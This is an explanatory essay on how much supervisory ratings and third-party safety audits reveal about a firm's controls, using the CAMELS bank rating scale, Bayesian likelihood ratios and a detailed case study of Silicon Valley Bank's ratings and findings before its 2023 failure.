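# Whether supervisory ratings and third-party safety audits are evidence of a firm's controls

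## What do a supervisory rating and a safety audit say about a firm?

A supervisory rating is the grade a regulator gives a firm after inspecting it. A safety audit is a check by an outside body other than the regulator, usually against a written standard. US regulators have graded banks on a common scale since 1979. Clothing brands and food retailers ask their suppliers for audits, and outside groups now rate the companies that build the most capable AI systems. People rely on these ratings and audits because they cannot inspect the firm themselves.

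Firms sometimes get a good rating or pass a safety audit shortly before a disaster. Silicon Valley Bank had satisfactory supervisory ratings for years before it failed in March 2023. A fire in September 2012 killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi that had received a certificate under a workplace standard weeks earlier. How much should a favourable result raise confidence in a firm?

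### Controls

Most readers of a rating want to know about the firm's controls. A control is a measure that a firm relies on to prevent, detect or limit a specified harm. Examples include a limit on how much a trader may stake, a second signature on large payments, a gas alarm, and a wall between the fuel store and the furnace.

A control's design effectiveness is whether it would do its job if it worked as described. Its operating effectiveness is whether it did work that way over a stated period, such as the past year. A fire door on an office stairwell, for example, has to hold back smoke and flame for long enough when shut, and it has to stay shut. A steel door that staff wedge open every summer is well designed but operates badly. A plywood door is badly designed even if it always swings closed, because it would burn through in minutes. An inspector can judge the design in an afternoon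 from the drawings and the manufacturer's test report. The wedge is harder to catch because staff will remove it on the morning of the visit. To learn about the rest of the year, the inspector needs something like an unannounced visit or the log of a sensor on the frame.

### Examinations, audits and certificates

An examination is a regulator's own inspection of a firm, using legal powers to see non-public information. A third-party audit is an assessment by an outside body, other than the regulator, of a firm's claims or practices against stated criteria. A certification is a statement by an outside body that a firm meets a named standard, valid for a stated scope and period. Scope means the sites, systems, risks and dates that the assessor covered. A certification often rests on an audit, though the public may see only the certificate. The usual arrangements, with US banking as the model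 for examinations, are these:

| | Examination | Third-party audit | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | The regulator | The firm, a customer or an investor; sometimes a law requires it | The firm, often because a buyer insists |
| Who pays | The regulator, often from fees on the firms it supervises | Usually the firm | Usually the firm |
| Access | A legal right to records and staff | What the contract allows | What the contract and the certifier's rules allow |
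| Conclusion | A grade, and a list of deficiencies | An opinion on the stated claims or criteria | The firm meets the standard |
| Who may read it | The firm's leadership and the regulators | Whoever the contract names; sometimes the public gets a summary | Anyone may see the certificate, few the report behind it |

Bank examiners and auditors differ most in their access to information. *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), the manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, says examiners must have access to all of a bank's records and employees. If a bank obstructs them, their regional office intervenes to get the information. An auditor obstructed by a client can complain, qualify the opinion or resign.

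Outside assessors of AI developers can be in a weak position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who let outsiders see non-public information currently do so, in most cases, under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The paper proposes regular outside audits of the leading AI developers. The word "audit" reveals little about how thorough an assessment was, so the paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels for the confidence that an audit supports.

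Banks, like firms that hire safety auditors, pay for their own examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, funds its examinations from charges on the institutions it regulates, according to Coin Insider's *OCC Sets 35% Regulatory Assessment Discount for Stablecoin Reserve Assets From 2027* (2026). But a bank that dislikes its grade cannot replace the examiner without changing its charter, and with it its regulator, whereas a firm that hires its own auditor can try another one the next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor in this way.

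All these results become out of date. The FDIC must carry out a full on-site examination of each state bank it supervises at least once every 12 months. The interval can be 18 months if the bank has under $3 billion in assets, is well capitalised, and earned one of the top two grades both overall and for its management (a few further conditions apply). Small banks with good grades can therefore go longer between examinations, so favourable grades are probably older, on average, than unfavourable ones. AI developers change their systems much faster than banks change their loan books, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

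### The CAMELS scale

Much of the evidence on supervisory ratings comes from American banking. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US regulators agree on common standards for examinations, adopted the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System in 1979. Everyone calls it CAMELS, after the six components that examiners grade:

- capital adequacy: whether the bank has enough of its own funds to absorb losses;
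- asset quality: how sound its loans and investments are;
- management: how well the board and executives run the bank and handle its risks;
- earnings: whether profits are large and steady enough to support the business;
- liquidity: whether the bank can pay when depositors and creditors want their money;
- sensitivity to market risk: how far a change in interest rates or other prices would hurt it.

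The FFIEC's revised *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) added the last of these. In December 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced the final form of a further revision, which keeps the basic structure. OCC examiners will keep using the existing version until their agency adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

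Supervisors grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank as a whole a composite rating on the same scale. Lopez (1999), in *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*, puts the main dividing line between 2 and 3: banks with a 1 or 2 give supervisors little or no concern, and banks with a 3, 4 or 5 give them moderate to extreme concern. The existing definitions, reproduced by the Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner, describe a bank with a composite 1 as "sound in every respect" and a bank with a 2 as "fundamentally sound". The definitions that the FFIEC put out for comment in May 2026 mention failure only for grades 3 to 5. It "appears unlikely" at grade 3, is "a distinct possibility" at grade 4 and is "highly probable" at grade 5.

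Examiners set the composite rating by judgement, not by averaging the components. They may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank, and the existing rules tell them to give management "special consideration". The Management component comes closest in CAMELS to a grade for controls. The FDIC considers the quality of management to be usually the best indicator of how well a bank identifies and controls its risks, and it asks examiners to support the grade with a written assessment of whether the bank's policies and procedures are effective.

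The FFIEC conceded in 1996 that subjectivity in applying such a scale "cannot be eliminated", especially when examiners grade policies and processes. Examiners tried the revised system in 185 examinations that year and found few differences between the old grades and the new. This is some reassurance that the revision did not change the scale, but it is not evidence that either version identified the banks with poor controls.

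Examiners issue supervisory findings as well as a grade. These are specific deficiencies that they formally tell the firm to correct. US regulators call an important class of them "matters requiring attention". A rule that takes effect on 2 November 2026 separates these from "supervisory observations", which cover lesser weaknesses and require no correction, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). A bank can have a composite 2 and open findings at the same time, so someone who knows only the grade is missing the information about particular controls.

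In practice, most outsiders see neither. Ratings go to a bank's board, its senior management and the supervisors, and Lopez notes that the agencies never release them publicly, even after a delay. The examination report remains the regulator's property, and OCC (2019) reminded banks that they may not disclose any part of it, including the CAMELS rating, without written permission except in very limited circumstances. Some insurers had asked banks for their ratings before covering directors and officers against lawsuits, and in 2005 the FDIC and its fellow regulators warned banks not to share them. The main exception is the official review that follows some bank failures, which often publishes the ratings.

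### Four inferences from a favourable result

Someone who learns that a firm passed might conclude any of four things:

1. The firm met the assessor's criteria.
2. The firm's controls are well designed.
3. The controls work.
4. The firm will not fail or have a disaster.

Each of these needs more evidence than the one above it. Suppose an auditor visits a warehouse to check it against a standard that requires a fire door on every stairwell and a written evacuation plan. To conclude that the warehouse met the criteria, a reader must trust that the auditor was competent and honest, that the records were genuine, and that the visit covered the whole building.

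The reader can conclude that the controls are well designed only if they also know that the criteria fit the hazard. An evacuation plan that would not work can still meet a requirement for a written plan. If the owner has begun to store lithium batteries, a door built for a paper fire may be unsuitable. Someone has to compare the control with the harm it is meant to prevent, and a checklist may not require that.

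An auditor cannot tell from one day's observation whether the controls work over time. They would need records from across the year, a sample the firm did not choose, or a test such as an unannounced drill.

A forecast that a firm will avoid disaster has to account for everything that affects the outcome besides the controls the auditor checked, such as how often fires start, whether some hazard has no control at all, and what the owner changes after the auditor leaves. Working controls make disaster less likely but don't rule it out. A warehouse with its fire doors wedged open can go thirty years without a fire, so a record without fires is only weak evidence that the controls were working.

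Most of the CAMELS components grade a bank's financial condition at least as much as its controls, and a bank with ample capital and high earnings can survive years of poor controls. A composite rating might therefore predict failure fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether the bank's limits and approvals work.

### How much a result should change one's mind

A favourable rating is evidence that a firm will survive only if survivors get such ratings more often than failures do. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. For a favourable rating and some stated period, say the next two years, it is

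likelihood ratio = P(favourable rating | firm will fail) ÷ P(favourable rating | firm will not fail)

where P means "the probability of" and the upright bar means "given that". The ratio enters a simple rule:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The prior odds of failure come from the base rate, which is how common failure is before considering the rating. The posterior odds are the odds a reader should assign after learning the rating. The rule is Bayes' theorem written in terms of odds. Dividing the theorem for "will fail" by the theorem for "will not fail" cancels out the overall frequency of favourable ratings.

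A ratio of 1 means that failures and survivors get good grades equally often, so the reader learns nothing from a good grade. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more reassuring a good grade is. Two people who agree on the ratio can still arrive at very different odds of failure if their prior odds differ.

The same rule works for hidden weaknesses, with "has a serious weakness" in place of "will fail". Here the detection rate matters: the share of firms with a serious weakness whose weakness the assessor finds. If a firm gets a favourable result whenever the assessor finds nothing serious, and only then, the likelihood ratio is

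(1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of sound firms in which the assessor wrongly reports a serious weakness. An assessor who misses most weaknesses and rarely raises a false alarm produces a ratio close to 1, however thick the report. If the assessor finds serious weaknesses and awards the good grade anyway, the ratio is worse than the formula implies.

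The share of failed firms that had good ratings is easy to confuse with the share of well-rated firms that fail. When failure is rare and good ratings are common, the first share, P(favourable rating | failed), can be high while the second, P(failed | favourable rating), is low. Similarly, most drivers who crash hold a valid licence, but few licence holders crash in a given year.

The claim about the failures also doesn't show by itself that the ratings are worthless. It gives the share of failed firms that had good grades, but the likelihood ratio also requires the share of surviving firms that had them. If nearly every survivor had a good grade and only a bare majority of the failures did, the grade is informative.

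A rating can affect the outcome it is supposed to forecast. When a bank first drops to a composite 3 or worse, the FDIC has its supervisors deliver a letter requiring the bank to get the regional director's non-objection before any transaction that would materially change its balance sheet. Some banks may survive because they got a bad rating, which will then look like a mistake in the data.

Confidentiality makes the confusion worse for outsiders, who mostly learn a bank's ratings from the review that follows its failure. Nearly all the cases they know of are therefore failures, and they overlook the well-rated banks that didn't fail.

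## How did Silicon Valley Bank keep good ratings while its controls were weak?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). After SVB failed on 10 March 2023, the Federal Reserve published examination reports and letters that it would normally keep confidential. Readers can use these documents to compare each rating with what the examiners knew when they gave it. The case is a poor guide to how often ratings mislead, because failures like this are rare.

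Two official reviews appeared that year. The Federal Reserve (2023) published the first in April. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw it, and staff who had not supervised SVB carried it out. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General published the second, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), in September. The law requires such a review when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million.

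SVB's customers were technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. According to the Inspector General, the bank grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and put much of the new money into long-dated bonds. Interest rates rose in 2022 and the bonds lost value. By the end of that year, SVB had unrealised losses of about $15.2 billion on the bonds it meant to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its total equity of $15.5 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's bank regulator closed the bank.

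### The grades

Examiners from the San Francisco Fed and the California regulator graded SVB jointly. The Federal Reserve's own table of CAMELS ratings includes these:

| Date of letter | Composite | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2018 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
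| 17 August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each letter covers the previous year's examination cycle, so the Management ratings of 2 for 2018, 2019 and 2020 are in the letters of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Capital, asset quality and earnings got a 2 every time.

SVB's composite rating fell to 3 in August 2022, according to tables from both the Fed and the Inspector General. A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrongly gives the last composite rating as a 2. The error may come from how the Fed filed the documents. The August 2022 ratings came in a letter that the Fed lists among the holding company's documents, so the last CAMELS report on the Fed's list that includes ratings is from May 2021.

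SVB's composite rating therefore became unfavourable seven months before the bank failed. However, its ratings for liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the two components most closely related to its failure, were both still 2 on the day it closed.

### What examiners knew, 2018 to March 2023

In the letter of March 2019, examiners told SVB that it still needed "significant efforts" to make its risk management meet official guidance. They had also noticed that its funding came mainly from private equity and venture capital firms, whose deposits move in large and irregular amounts, and that managers had not formally addressed this risk. They issued a finding on liquidity risk management but still graded liquidity 1, because SVB had ample funds on favourable terms.

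A year later, the examiners said the independent risk function lacked the authority, tools and resources to monitor and test controls. They still rated management 2 and liquidity 1, and now called the deposit base "generally well-diversified".

When the pandemic began, the Fed paused on-site work at regional banks, judged SVB to be low risk and cancelled five targeted examinations there. SVB had $113 billion in assets by the end of 2020.

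In early 2021, after an examination of SVB's technology went badly, the San Francisco Fed came close to cutting the bank's Management rating from 2 to 3 and told the bank to expect an enforcement action. After talks with staff at the Board of Governors and with the California regulator, officials decided to monitor SVB's progress instead. In their May 2021 letter, examiners called management "reactive as opposed to proactive" about some risks and issued two new findings on credit risk, but they again rated Management 2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of Barr's review, notes that examiners judged the board and senior managers "effective" throughout SVB's years as a regional bank.

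The record on interest-rate risk is worse. As a control, SVB set a limit on how far its economic value of equity could fall if interest rates jumped. This is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. Old bonds lose value when rates rise because new ones pay more, and the limit was meant to keep that loss tolerable. An internal chart shows that SVB was in breach of the limit for most of the time from September 2020 to October 2022. Managers told the board's risk committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew.

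In April 2022 SVB's managers reduced the bank's measured risk by assuming that depositors would leave their low-interest deposits in place for longer, though the bank's actual bonds and deposits were the same as before. In such a model, a bank gains when rates rise and it still pays its depositors little, so deposits that stay longer produce a bigger gain to offset the loss on the bonds.

The examiners could see the breaches during their CAMELS examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2020 an examiner proposed an advisory, a written comment weaker than a finding, about SVB's failure to escalate the breaches and act on them. In 2021 an examiner proposed an observation about key assumptions the bank had not tested. None of this led to a formal finding on the limits, and the Sensitivity rating stayed at 2.

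SVB moved into the Fed's programme for large banks in 2021, and a better-staffed examination of its liquidity began that August. Examiners found basic weaknesses in every area they reviewed. On 2 November 2021 they sent SVB six findings, two of them classed as "matters requiring immediate attention". SVB's stress test assumed too slow an outflow of deposits, and its emergency funding plan relied on sources the bank had not tested enough. SVB's official liquidity rating still stayed at 1, or "strong", for the next nine months.

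The new team also considered downgrading SVB's governance rating that autumn, but postponed the decision until after another examination. On 31 May 2022 that examination produced three more urgent findings: the board's oversight was inadequate, the risk-management programme was ineffective, and internal audit did not challenge managers enough. In June the Board's surveillance staff named SVB's parent company among the institutions with the highest unrealised losses, and warned that such institutions might have to realise those losses if depositors left.

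Examiners finally lowered SVB's composite and Management ratings to 3 on 17 August 2022. They lowered the Liquidity rating only to 2, writing that SVB's liquidity reflected "a sufficient buffer" even after stress. At the end of that month, SVB's own stress test showed it about $18 billion short of the liquidity it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October, its managers changed this test's assumptions too, cutting the modelled need by a total of about $13 billion.

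On 15 November 2022, examiners issued their finding on interest-rate risk. It concerned SVB's forecasts, which had predicted increases in interest income while that income fell. The same letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), postponed the year's ratings until the first quarter of 2023 so that they would arrive with the holding company's. Supervisors had already agreed to lower the Sensitivity rating to 3, but they never issued the downgrade. In January 2023 they discussed the ratings again and, according to the Inspector General, did not propose a lower one for liquidity. On 14 February staff told the Board of Governors that SVB's unrealised losses equalled 110% of its capital. The enforcement agreement that supervisors had planned since August was still a draft when the bank failed.

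### Why the downgrades came so late

The Fed supervised banks with between $10 billion and $100 billion in assets in one programme and larger banks in another, with bigger teams and stricter standards. The dividing line was $50 billion until 2018, when SVB was about to cross it. That year Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks and the Fed raised its line to $100 billion. Barr's reviewers estimate that this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. The hours examiners spent on SVB fell from 2017 to 2019, even as it grew. One examiner would review interest-rate risk, the investment portfolio and sometimes liquidity in two or three weeks. The Fed formed a larger team only after SVB crossed the $100 billion line, and the Inspector General reports that key members were still joining in August 2022.

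SVB's good grades also reduced the scrutiny that might have overturned them. Fed guidelines led examiners to do lighter reviews wherever risk looked low or risk management looked satisfactory, and SVB's liquidity grade of 1 made liquidity look like one of those areas. The satisfactory Sensitivity rating likewise made a full review of interest-rate risk seem less urgent, and the large-bank team postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 so that it could examine governance and liquidity first. SVB's four 2s in a row were much weaker evidence than four independent ratings would have been, because each grade influenced how closely examiners looked the next time.

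The large-bank team inherited the ratings as well. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the old rating "set the default view of the bank as a well-managed firm". The team discussed a downgrade in autumn 2021 but felt that it needed more evidence to contradict colleagues who had given the bank a 2 only a few months earlier. It would not have needed that evidence to repeat the 2. Such a standard tends to leave old ratings in place, which does the most harm when a bank is changing fast.

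Many people also had to agree on ratings. Ratings for large banks went through the San Francisco team, a committee for the whole Federal Reserve System and staff at the Board, and the California regulator helped grade the bank itself. The *Key Takeaways* call the approach "too deliberative" and the environment "consensus-driven". The enforcement agreement took so long to draft partly because officials wondered whether to wait for the results of upcoming examinations.

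Barr's review also blames a change in supervisory policy. Staff told the reviewers that, from 2018, supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. The Federal Reserve concedes that no formal policy required this and that its effect on SVB is hard to judge. The best evidence of an effect is the enforcement action of early 2021, which the review says staff dropped because they felt that policymakers would not pursue it.

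Examiners kept SVB's Management rating at 2 in 2021 partly because the bank was performing well financially and its poor risk management had not yet led to losses. This was a mistake, because a bank can have weak controls well before it has losses. It also made the Management rating partly a measure of earnings, which were already rated separately.

Each year Board staff grade the regional Reserve Banks' supervision programmes. From 2019 to 2022 they rated both of the relevant San Francisco programmes "Strong" or "Effective", and the large-bank programme got "Strong" for 2022. Barr's reviewers saw a possible conflict, because Board staff helped to decide the banks' ratings and also oversaw the Reserve Bank's work.

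### The findings beneath the grade

SVB's composite rating was satisfactory until August 2022, but supervisors' findings gave a more accurate picture. Excluding four on consumer compliance, SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, 12 of them in the urgent class. Barr's review put the number at other banks at around 10, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

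Sorted by subject, the Federal Reserve's list of the 31 looks like this:

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside vendors | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Trust services | 1 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |

This list showed that SVB's controls were weak in many places. The six liquidity findings were close to the problem SVB later faced. Examiners had criticised its emergency funding plan in November 2021, and in March 2023 it could not raise cash against its bonds quickly enough. It had pledged little collateral to the discount window, the Fed's facility for lending to banks, and had never run a test transaction there.

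The list was less useful for judging which weakness mattered most. Nearly half of the findings concerned technology and vendors, and one concerned the interest-rate risk behind the losses. The list was also less informative earlier on, since only seven of the 31 findings predate the last composite rating of 2, in May 2021, and all seven belong to the technology group. At that time, the examiners' comments in the letters were better evidence of SVB's risk management than either the ratings or these findings.

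Supervisors can identify a weak control without getting it fixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that San Francisco Fed staff "generally accepted SVB's planned actions to correct deficiencies", as American Banker reported. In May 2022 the staff gave the bank seven more months to deal with a matter that had required immediate attention since November 2021. But a finding left open for that long is good evidence that a control isn't working, and better evidence than the composite rating.

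Hindsight helps here, of course. Everyone who has sorted through SVB's findings since March 2023 has known which ones to look for.

### Three accounts of the failure to act

Barr's review found that SVB's board and managers failed to manage the bank's risks. It also found that supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did find weaknesses, they did not get them fixed quickly enough. Looser rules and the change in supervisory policy made these failures worse, according to the review.

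Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who later took over Barr's post, called his review "the product of one board member" in June 2023 and complained that the other members had not seen it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*. Her own explanation is that supervisors concentrated on process when they should have looked at material financial risk. A witness made a similar criticism to the House Oversight Committee (2023) in May 2023, saying that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting".

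There is considerable evidence for this view. Examiners issued many findings about technology and data while SVB's bonds lost value, and they postponed the interest-rate examination so they could do one on governance. The Inspector General, who has no obvious stake in the dispute, also found that the large-bank programme tended to focus on risk management and its processes, and faulted the team for not acting on the surveillance staff's warnings.

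But process and financial risk are hard to separate at SVB. The breached limit and the untested plan for borrowing from the Fed were both processes, and enforcing the limit would have forced the bank to take less interest-rate risk. Supervisors also did look at financial results. Strong earnings helped keep the Management rating at 2, and supervisors judged liquidity to be sound because the bank held a large stock of bonds. Their mistake was to look at last year's results and simple ratios instead of asking what higher interest rates and nervous depositors would do to the bank. Bowman is right that they failed to ask this, but that doesn't mean examiners should have spent less time on controls.

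In March 2026 Bowman announced that the Fed had hired an outside firm to review the failure again, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). The firm is Starling, a consultancy. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the 2023 review as internal, with a short deadline and a limited scope, and says the new one "is not about assigning blame".

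*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) presented the first results on 18 September 2026. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's serious vulnerabilities by March 2022 but did not take "prompt and decisive action". Starling blames a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and confusion over who had the authority to decide. Starling found that the delay was not caused by the regulatory changes of 2018 or by any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, who left the post in October 2021, before the vulnerabilities were most apparent.

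Starling and Barr's reviewers largely agree that staff hesitated, wanted more proof and waited for one another, but they disagree about why. Quarles's departure date is a fair point about the delays of 2022, but it has less bearing on the earlier ones. He was still in office when examiners began recording weak risk management in 2019, and when they dropped both the Management downgrade and the enforcement action in early 2021. Barr's case relies heavily on what staff said in interviews after the failure, when blaming a policy was more comfortable than blaming their own judgement. A cautious culture and pressure from above could also have worked together, and neither review has a reliable way to separate their effects.

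Senators question whether Starling can be neutral. Quarles chairs a Starling project on bank supervision, according to the firm's publication, Starling Insights. In a letter to Bowman published in June by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators argued that the 2023 review had confirmed the effect of Quarles's effort to change the supervisory culture. In a July letter, also from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked the Fed's inspector general whether a new review, after at least three government ones, was "waste". They cited reports that Starling had requested two extensions and was trying to renegotiate its contract. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said in September that the review appeared to "rewrite history". Starling's Stephen Scott had promised "facts, not politics", according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers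 aren't so sure*.

The tie to Quarles is a real reason for caution about the finding that clears him. Barr had a stake too, because he had been in charge of supervision since July 2022 and oversaw a review that blamed policies that predated him. The initial findings are also more limited than one might expect from a new investigation. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes them as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. The Fed did not release the full report in September and does not appear to have published a final version by the start of December 2026.

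### Changes to supervision in 2026

The Fed has begun to reorganise its supervision before the final report. Examiners' unresolved concerns now go directly to senior officials in monthly reports, and examiners have more freedom to respond to material vulnerabilities, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. The monthly reports address a real fault, because at SVB the people who saw a problem had to persuade several committees before anything was done. Bowman cited the Starling review again in testimony that the Fed published on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

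The Fed is also moving towards fewer formal findings. Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026), a law firm's account of a banking conference, describes supervision that focuses on material financial risk and uses supervisory observations more, which banks may deal with through their own procedures. In one example from the conference, a new lending programme without sufficient controls might at first get only an observation, which could become a formal finding if the bank did nothing.

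A shorter list of findings could help if examiners used it to insist that a bank fix its most important problems, which they failed to do with SVB's 31 findings. But a shorter list would also contain less information about the bank's controls, and SVB's findings were more informative than its rating. Informal comments may not get problems fixed either. Examiners noted in 2020 and 2021 that SVB had breached its interest-rate limits but didn't issue a finding, and SVB was still exceeding the limits in October 2022.

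## How well do bank ratings predict failure?

SVB had a composite rating of 2 until seven months before it failed, and a 3 on the day it closed. Outsiders can't easily check whether other failed banks had such mild ratings, because the agencies keep ratings confidential. Most of the research comes from economists who work for or with the regulators.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023, matched to the quarterly accounts of about 10,000 banks, of which about 550 failed. (This is the New York Fed paper that misstates SVB's last composite rating, but an error about one bank out of 550 failures hardly affects the results.) The paper counts a bank as failed if it closed and either was liquidated or passed some or all of its deposit business to another bank.

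Their distribution of composite ratings counts each bank once for every quarter in which it appears:

| Composite rating | Banks within a year of failure | Banks within five years of failure | Banks that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 33% |
| 2 | 6% | 46% | 57% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 7% |
| 4 | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 70% | 24% | 1% |
| *1 or 2* | *7%* | *52%* | *90%* |
| *4 or 5* | *87%* | *37%* | *3%* |

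SVB was unusual, because examiners had usually given a bank the worst grade on the scale in the last year before it failed. But over the five years before they failed, banks had a good rating slightly more than half the time.

### How far a rating should move the odds

These shares are the two numbers that the likelihood ratio needs. For a good rating and failure within a year, the ratio is 0.07 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.078. Multiplying the odds of failure by 0.078 is the same as dividing them by about 13. The other ratios work the same way:

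| Rating | Odds of failure within a year | Odds of failure within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | divide by about 13 | divide by about 1.7 |
| 4 or 5 | multiply by about 29 | multiply by about 12 |

To turn these into probabilities, a reader needs a base rate. Suppose that 0.3% of banks fail within a year and 1.5% within five years, which is close to the rates in the sample. A 1.5% chance means odds of 0.015 ÷ 0.985, or 0.0152. A good rating multiplies those odds by 0.58 (that is, 0.52 ÷ 0.90) and brings them to 0.0088, a probability of about 0.9%. The full set, as an illustration:

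| | Before the rating | After a 1 or 2 | After a 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure within a year | 0.3% | 0.02% | 8% |
| Chance of failure within five years | 1.5% | 0.9% | 16% |

A good rating is therefore weak evidence about the next five years, because nearly every bank has one. Such a common grade can reassure a reader only if examiners almost always withhold it from banks that will fail, and they do this in the last year before failure but not much earlier. A rating of 4 or 5 is strong evidence, because very few of the banks that survive receive one. It makes failure much more likely, but on these figures a bank with a 4 or 5 still has about an 84% chance of lasting five years.

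These figures are calculated from rounded shares, and rounding matters most for the small ones. The 3% of survivors rated 4 or 5 is the sum of a rounded 2% and a rounded 1%, so the true share could be from 2% to 4%. The multiplier of 29 could therefore be from about 22 to 44. The divisor of 13 could be between 11 and 15. Rounding affects the 1.7 less because both of its shares are large.

The five-year figures may still overstate how well ratings predict failure, because they appear to include the last year before failure, when nearly every failing bank has a bad rating. If each of the five years contributed equally, about 63% of the observations of failing banks from the four earlier years would show a good rating. A good rating would then reduce the odds of failure by a factor of only about 1.4.

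Treating 1 and 2 as a single good rating also hides a large difference between them. A 1 lowers the estimated odds that a bank will fail within five years by a factor of about 5.5, while a 2 lowers them by a factor of only about 1.2. Learning in 2019 that SVB had a 2 would therefore have barely changed an estimate of whether it would still be open in 2024.

In the year before they fail, banks have a 3 about as often as surviving banks do, because most failing banks have already dropped to a 4 or 5. A 3 on its own therefore barely moves the estimated chance of failure in the coming year from the base rate. But the odds of failure for a bank with a 3 are still roughly eight times those for a bank with a 2, so SVB's downgrade in August 2022 was informative for anyone who had relied on the earlier grade.

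### Ratings and public accounts compared

Correia and colleagues also measured how well the ratings separate failures from survivors, mainly using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If one bank that will fail within a year and one that will not are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the model assigns the higher risk to the bank that will fail, with ties counting as half. A model that uses only the composite rating and the bank's age scores 96%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

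A regulator could use such a model to draw up a watch list. According to the paper, the list could include about 75% of the coming failures while wrongly including fewer than 1% of the other banks. A longer list could include close to 90% of the failures while wrongly including about 5% of the others. That accuracy is impressive, but failures are so rare that most banks on the longer list would survive. In a system of 10,000 banks, where about 29 fail in a year, it would contain some 26 future failures and 500 other banks.

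The authors then built rival models from accounts that banks must publish. These use a bank's net income relative to its assets, its reliance on time deposits (fixed-term savings, which tend to be an expensive source of funds), and the growth of its loans over the past three years. The scores below come from a test in which each model could use only data available at the time of the prediction:

| Failure occurs | Rating | Public accounts | Loan growth alone | Rating and accounts together |
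|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 96% | 94% | 72% | 96% |
| In two to three years | 76% | 83% | 67% | 86% |
| In four to five years | 66% | 78% | 74% | 79% |

Ratings predict bank failure slightly better than the bank's accounts do, but only for failures within a year. For failures four to five years away, they do worse than a simple calculation of how fast the bank has been lending, which anyone can do. The ratings are not public.

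A bank that is lending recklessly can report good earnings and sound assets for years, because new loans bring in interest from the start and have had no time to go bad. Correia and colleagues found that ratings were only slightly worse at fast-growing banks, though those banks failed more often over the next five years. Credit grew rapidly from 2000 to 2007, yet the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low. In a conference presentation of the work, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) called the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive". Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may neglect downside risk much as bank investors do, or may avoid acting because restraining a growing bank that turns out to be healthy does economic and political harm.

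Adding the examiners' rating to a bank's accounts considerably improves predictions of failure within a year, although the AUC barely changes. The paper also reports a measure better suited to rare events, which is the share of flagged banks that fail within the year when each model's threshold is set to catch only a tenth of failures. That share is 28% for the rating alone, about 30% for the accounts alone and 50% for the two together, so examiners evidently know things that the accounts do not yet show.

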